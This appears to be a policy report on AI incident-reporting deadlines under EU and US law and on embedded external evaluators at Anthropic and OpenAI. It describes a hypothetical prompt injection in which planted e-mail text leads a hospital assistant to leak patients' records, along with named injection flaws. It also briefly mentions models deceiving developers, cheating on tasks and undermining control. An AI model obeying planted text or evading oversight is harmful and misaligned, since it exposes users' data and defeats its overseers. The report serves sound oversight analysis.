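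The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notice.

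The Act generally covers a program that people install, along with the remote services it needs to work, but not a chatbot that people use only through a website. Two customers could therefore suffer the same attack on the same model while only one is using a product that the Act covers.

### American laws aimed at catastrophes

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

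Very few chatbot failures would qualify. An attack that emptied a company's mailbox, for example, might not. The law covers stolen or altered model weights, or loss of control over a model, if these lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

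New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report similar kinds of incident. The difference between 72 hours and 15 days would matter a great deal in a catastrophe, but it hardly matters for prompt injection, which would not normally trigger either deadline.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required public safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would also have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In July the two introduced part of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which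 would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation called Fathom, supported the bill in a press release published by Capitol Releases. He argued that AI changes faster than any law can, so nobody should try to write perfect, permanent rules. He would rather have independent verifiers compete and be held accountable for real-world results. This could work for security, since a verifier can test an update the week it comes out. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the lenient ones may get most of the business.

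As of 4 December 2026, none of the three main federal proposals had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Proposed | No binding federal safety standards |
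| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Proposed | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Approval before release would not catch a weakness introduced by a later change to a filter or tool, unless the regulator also reviewed updates. Liability might do more for security, because a developer that must pay for the damage has a reason to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, and Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in less than four months.

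### A planted e-mail at a hospital

Suppose a Belgian hospital has an assistant that reads its e-mail and can search patients' records. A software company sells the assistant as a program for the hospital's computers, and rents the model from a large American developer that has signed the EU's code. The assistant reads an e-mail containing planted text and sends 300 patients' records to a stranger. A nurse notices the message at 9 a.m. on Monday and alerts management.

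The hospital has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to notify the data protection authority. It will almost certainly have to tell the patients too, because medical records are so sensitive. NIS2, an EU law on the security of essential services, also applies to hospitals and requires an early warning within 24 hours if an incident is significant. The leak of 300 medical records is probably significant, so that warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

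The other companies' deadlines start when they find out, which may be when the hospital phones them.

| Who reports | Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | GDPR | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours |
| Hospital | NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a month for a final report |
| Software company | Cyber Resilience Act | Awareness that an attacker has exploited its product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then 14 days once a fix exists |
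| Model developer | EU code of practice | Awareness that its model was involved in a serious incident | 5 or 15 days |
| Model developer | SB 53 | A critical safety incident, which this isn't | None |

The developer's deadline is the hardest to determine. Sending patients' records to a stranger may breach data protection law, and the 15-day deadline would then apply because that law protects a fundamental right. It might also be a serious cybersecurity breach, which would shorten the deadline to five days. The developer could argue that a leak at one hospital is too small to be either. If the hospital were American, federal health privacy law would allow up to 60 days to inform the patients, and the AI laws of California and New York would not add a deadline.

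If a researcher had found the flaw first, using a test account and made-up patients, none of these deadlines would have started, because no personal data would have leaked, no attacker would have exploited the product, and no serious incident would have occurred. Under the EU's code, this would be a near miss, an incident that could have happened but didn't. A developer has to mention near misses only when they appear to be connected to a serious incident it is reporting.

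If the researcher had opened real patients' records, however, the hospital might have had to report a breach, even if the researcher meant well. The GDPR's general duty to keep data secure also applies throughout, so a hospital that learns of the flaw and does nothing about it could be breaking the law without missing any deadline.

As far as anyone has reported, EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and CoSnitch were all of the second kind. The rules would not have required the companies to tell regulators about these flaws while repairing them.

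Even after a real theft, a deadline may never start to run, because each one depends on somebody becoming aware of the theft. If the nurse hadn't looked, the records might have been stolen without anyone noticing. Good logs help, but many assistants keep the wrong kind. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of people applying for consumer credit. The logs recorded the agents' tool calls, but nobody could match the calls to the decisions they had led to. An internal audit found the problem, which testing for attacks had missed. A hospital with such logs might find out that a record had gone to a stranger but not which e-mail had caused it.

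### Whether a report leads to a repair

Reporting rules can't make a company fix a flaw sooner. The Cyber Resilience Act's final report on an exploited flaw isn't due until there is a fix or workaround, so a company that takes longer to fix the flaw also gets longer to write the report. Under the EU's code, a company with an incident that remained unresolved for 230 days, the least time Microsoft could have taken to fix CoSnitch, would file a first report and about eight updates. The first report has to describe what the company intends to do, "if anything".

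A report can still help indirectly by giving an authority the facts it needs to use its other powers, such as the Commission's power since August 2026 to order changes to a model. Having to report every four weeks that a problem remains unsolved is also embarrassing, which may lead a manager to assign engineers to it sooner.

The repairs on record suggest that deadlines aren't usually what makes companies fix flaws quickly. Paradox.ai and Codeway closed their leaks within a day of a private warning because the faults were easy to fix and clearly serious. ChatGPhish took longer, partly because OpenAI and Permiso disagreed about whether it was a flaw.

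Companies mostly set their own timetable for handling flaws that researchers find. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks the researcher not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. It has also opened a separate public channel for safety problems specific to AI, a move that SecurityBrief US connects to attacks such as prompt injection. The new channel should reduce the number of reports that are moved back and forth between categories, as Permiso's was.

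The law comes closest to requiring repairs in a part of the Cyber Resilience Act that applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to fix vulnerabilities "without delay", whether or not anyone has exploited them. One argument against changing this to a fixed number of days is that a company can meet almost any deadline by blocking the exact text a researcher used. Radware got around OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak with little effort. A superficial repair would be less likely to satisfy a rule that also required the company to let the researcher test it.

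### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who work inside a company could find weaknesses before anybody is harmed. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or model design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

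METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows why those terms matter. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published report still includes the main finding, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but readers can't check it. When a British House of Commons committee asked about the missing material, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not share it even with the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

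OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of these organisations have described their terms in some detail, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
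| Subject | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control |
| Access | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning and selected internal tests | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff |
| What OpenAI can hold back | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

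Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused, according to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see findings that the public won't.

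These terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers were disappointed. Mowshowitz shares the criticism but points out that nobody forced OpenAI to give anyone access.

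Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal practice in security and protects users, provided the time is limited. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, which a six-week pilot can't provide.

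The bigger limitation for chatbot users is that the OpenAI pilots mostly examine whether a model might act against its developer, during training or inside the company. None of them is mainly about whether a stranger's e-mail can make ChatGPT act against its user. METR's access at Anthropic is broader and covers incidents and safety practices, so METR's researchers could look into this if they chose to.

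### Where small operators stand

Most of the new rules don't apply to the companies that put chatbots on their websites. The experts who drafted the EU's code assumed that it would apply to about five to 15 developers. They wanted the Commission to keep that number low, because hundreds of models may pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. SB 53 applies only to developers of very large models, and it allows fines only for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

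It is reasonable to exempt a business such as a furniture shop from rules about catastrophes, but the weaknesses De Ceukelaire found in customer-service chatbots came from how operators had set up the products. The model's developer can't fix those weaknesses and may never hear about them.

The GDPR covers the shop and gives it the same 72-hour deadline as OpenAI. The Cyber Resilience Act covers small companies that make software, but they can't be fined for missing the 24-hour warning deadline. Some industries add their own rules. Guda and colleagues point out that if planted text changes a lender's decision, the lender may give the applicant a false reason for refusing credit, which is illegal in the United States regardless of any other harm. Yet the main American guidance on how banks should manage their models, revised in April 2026, excludes generative AI and agents because they are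 "novel and rapidly evolving".

The most relevant document for small operators is a voluntary standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI published its baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223 in April 2025, building on a British code of practice, and has since made them a full European standard, EN 304 223. It sets out 13 principles for developers and operators, covering a system from design to retirement. Under the standard, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Anyone who connects an AI system to other systems should give it only the permissions it needs, as the NCSC also advises.

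The standard has no reporting deadlines, and ETSI can't fine anyone for ignoring it. But a large customer can require compliance in a contract, and a hospital is in a good position to do so. In the Belgian example, limiting the assistant's permissions would have helped the patients more than any of the deadlines.
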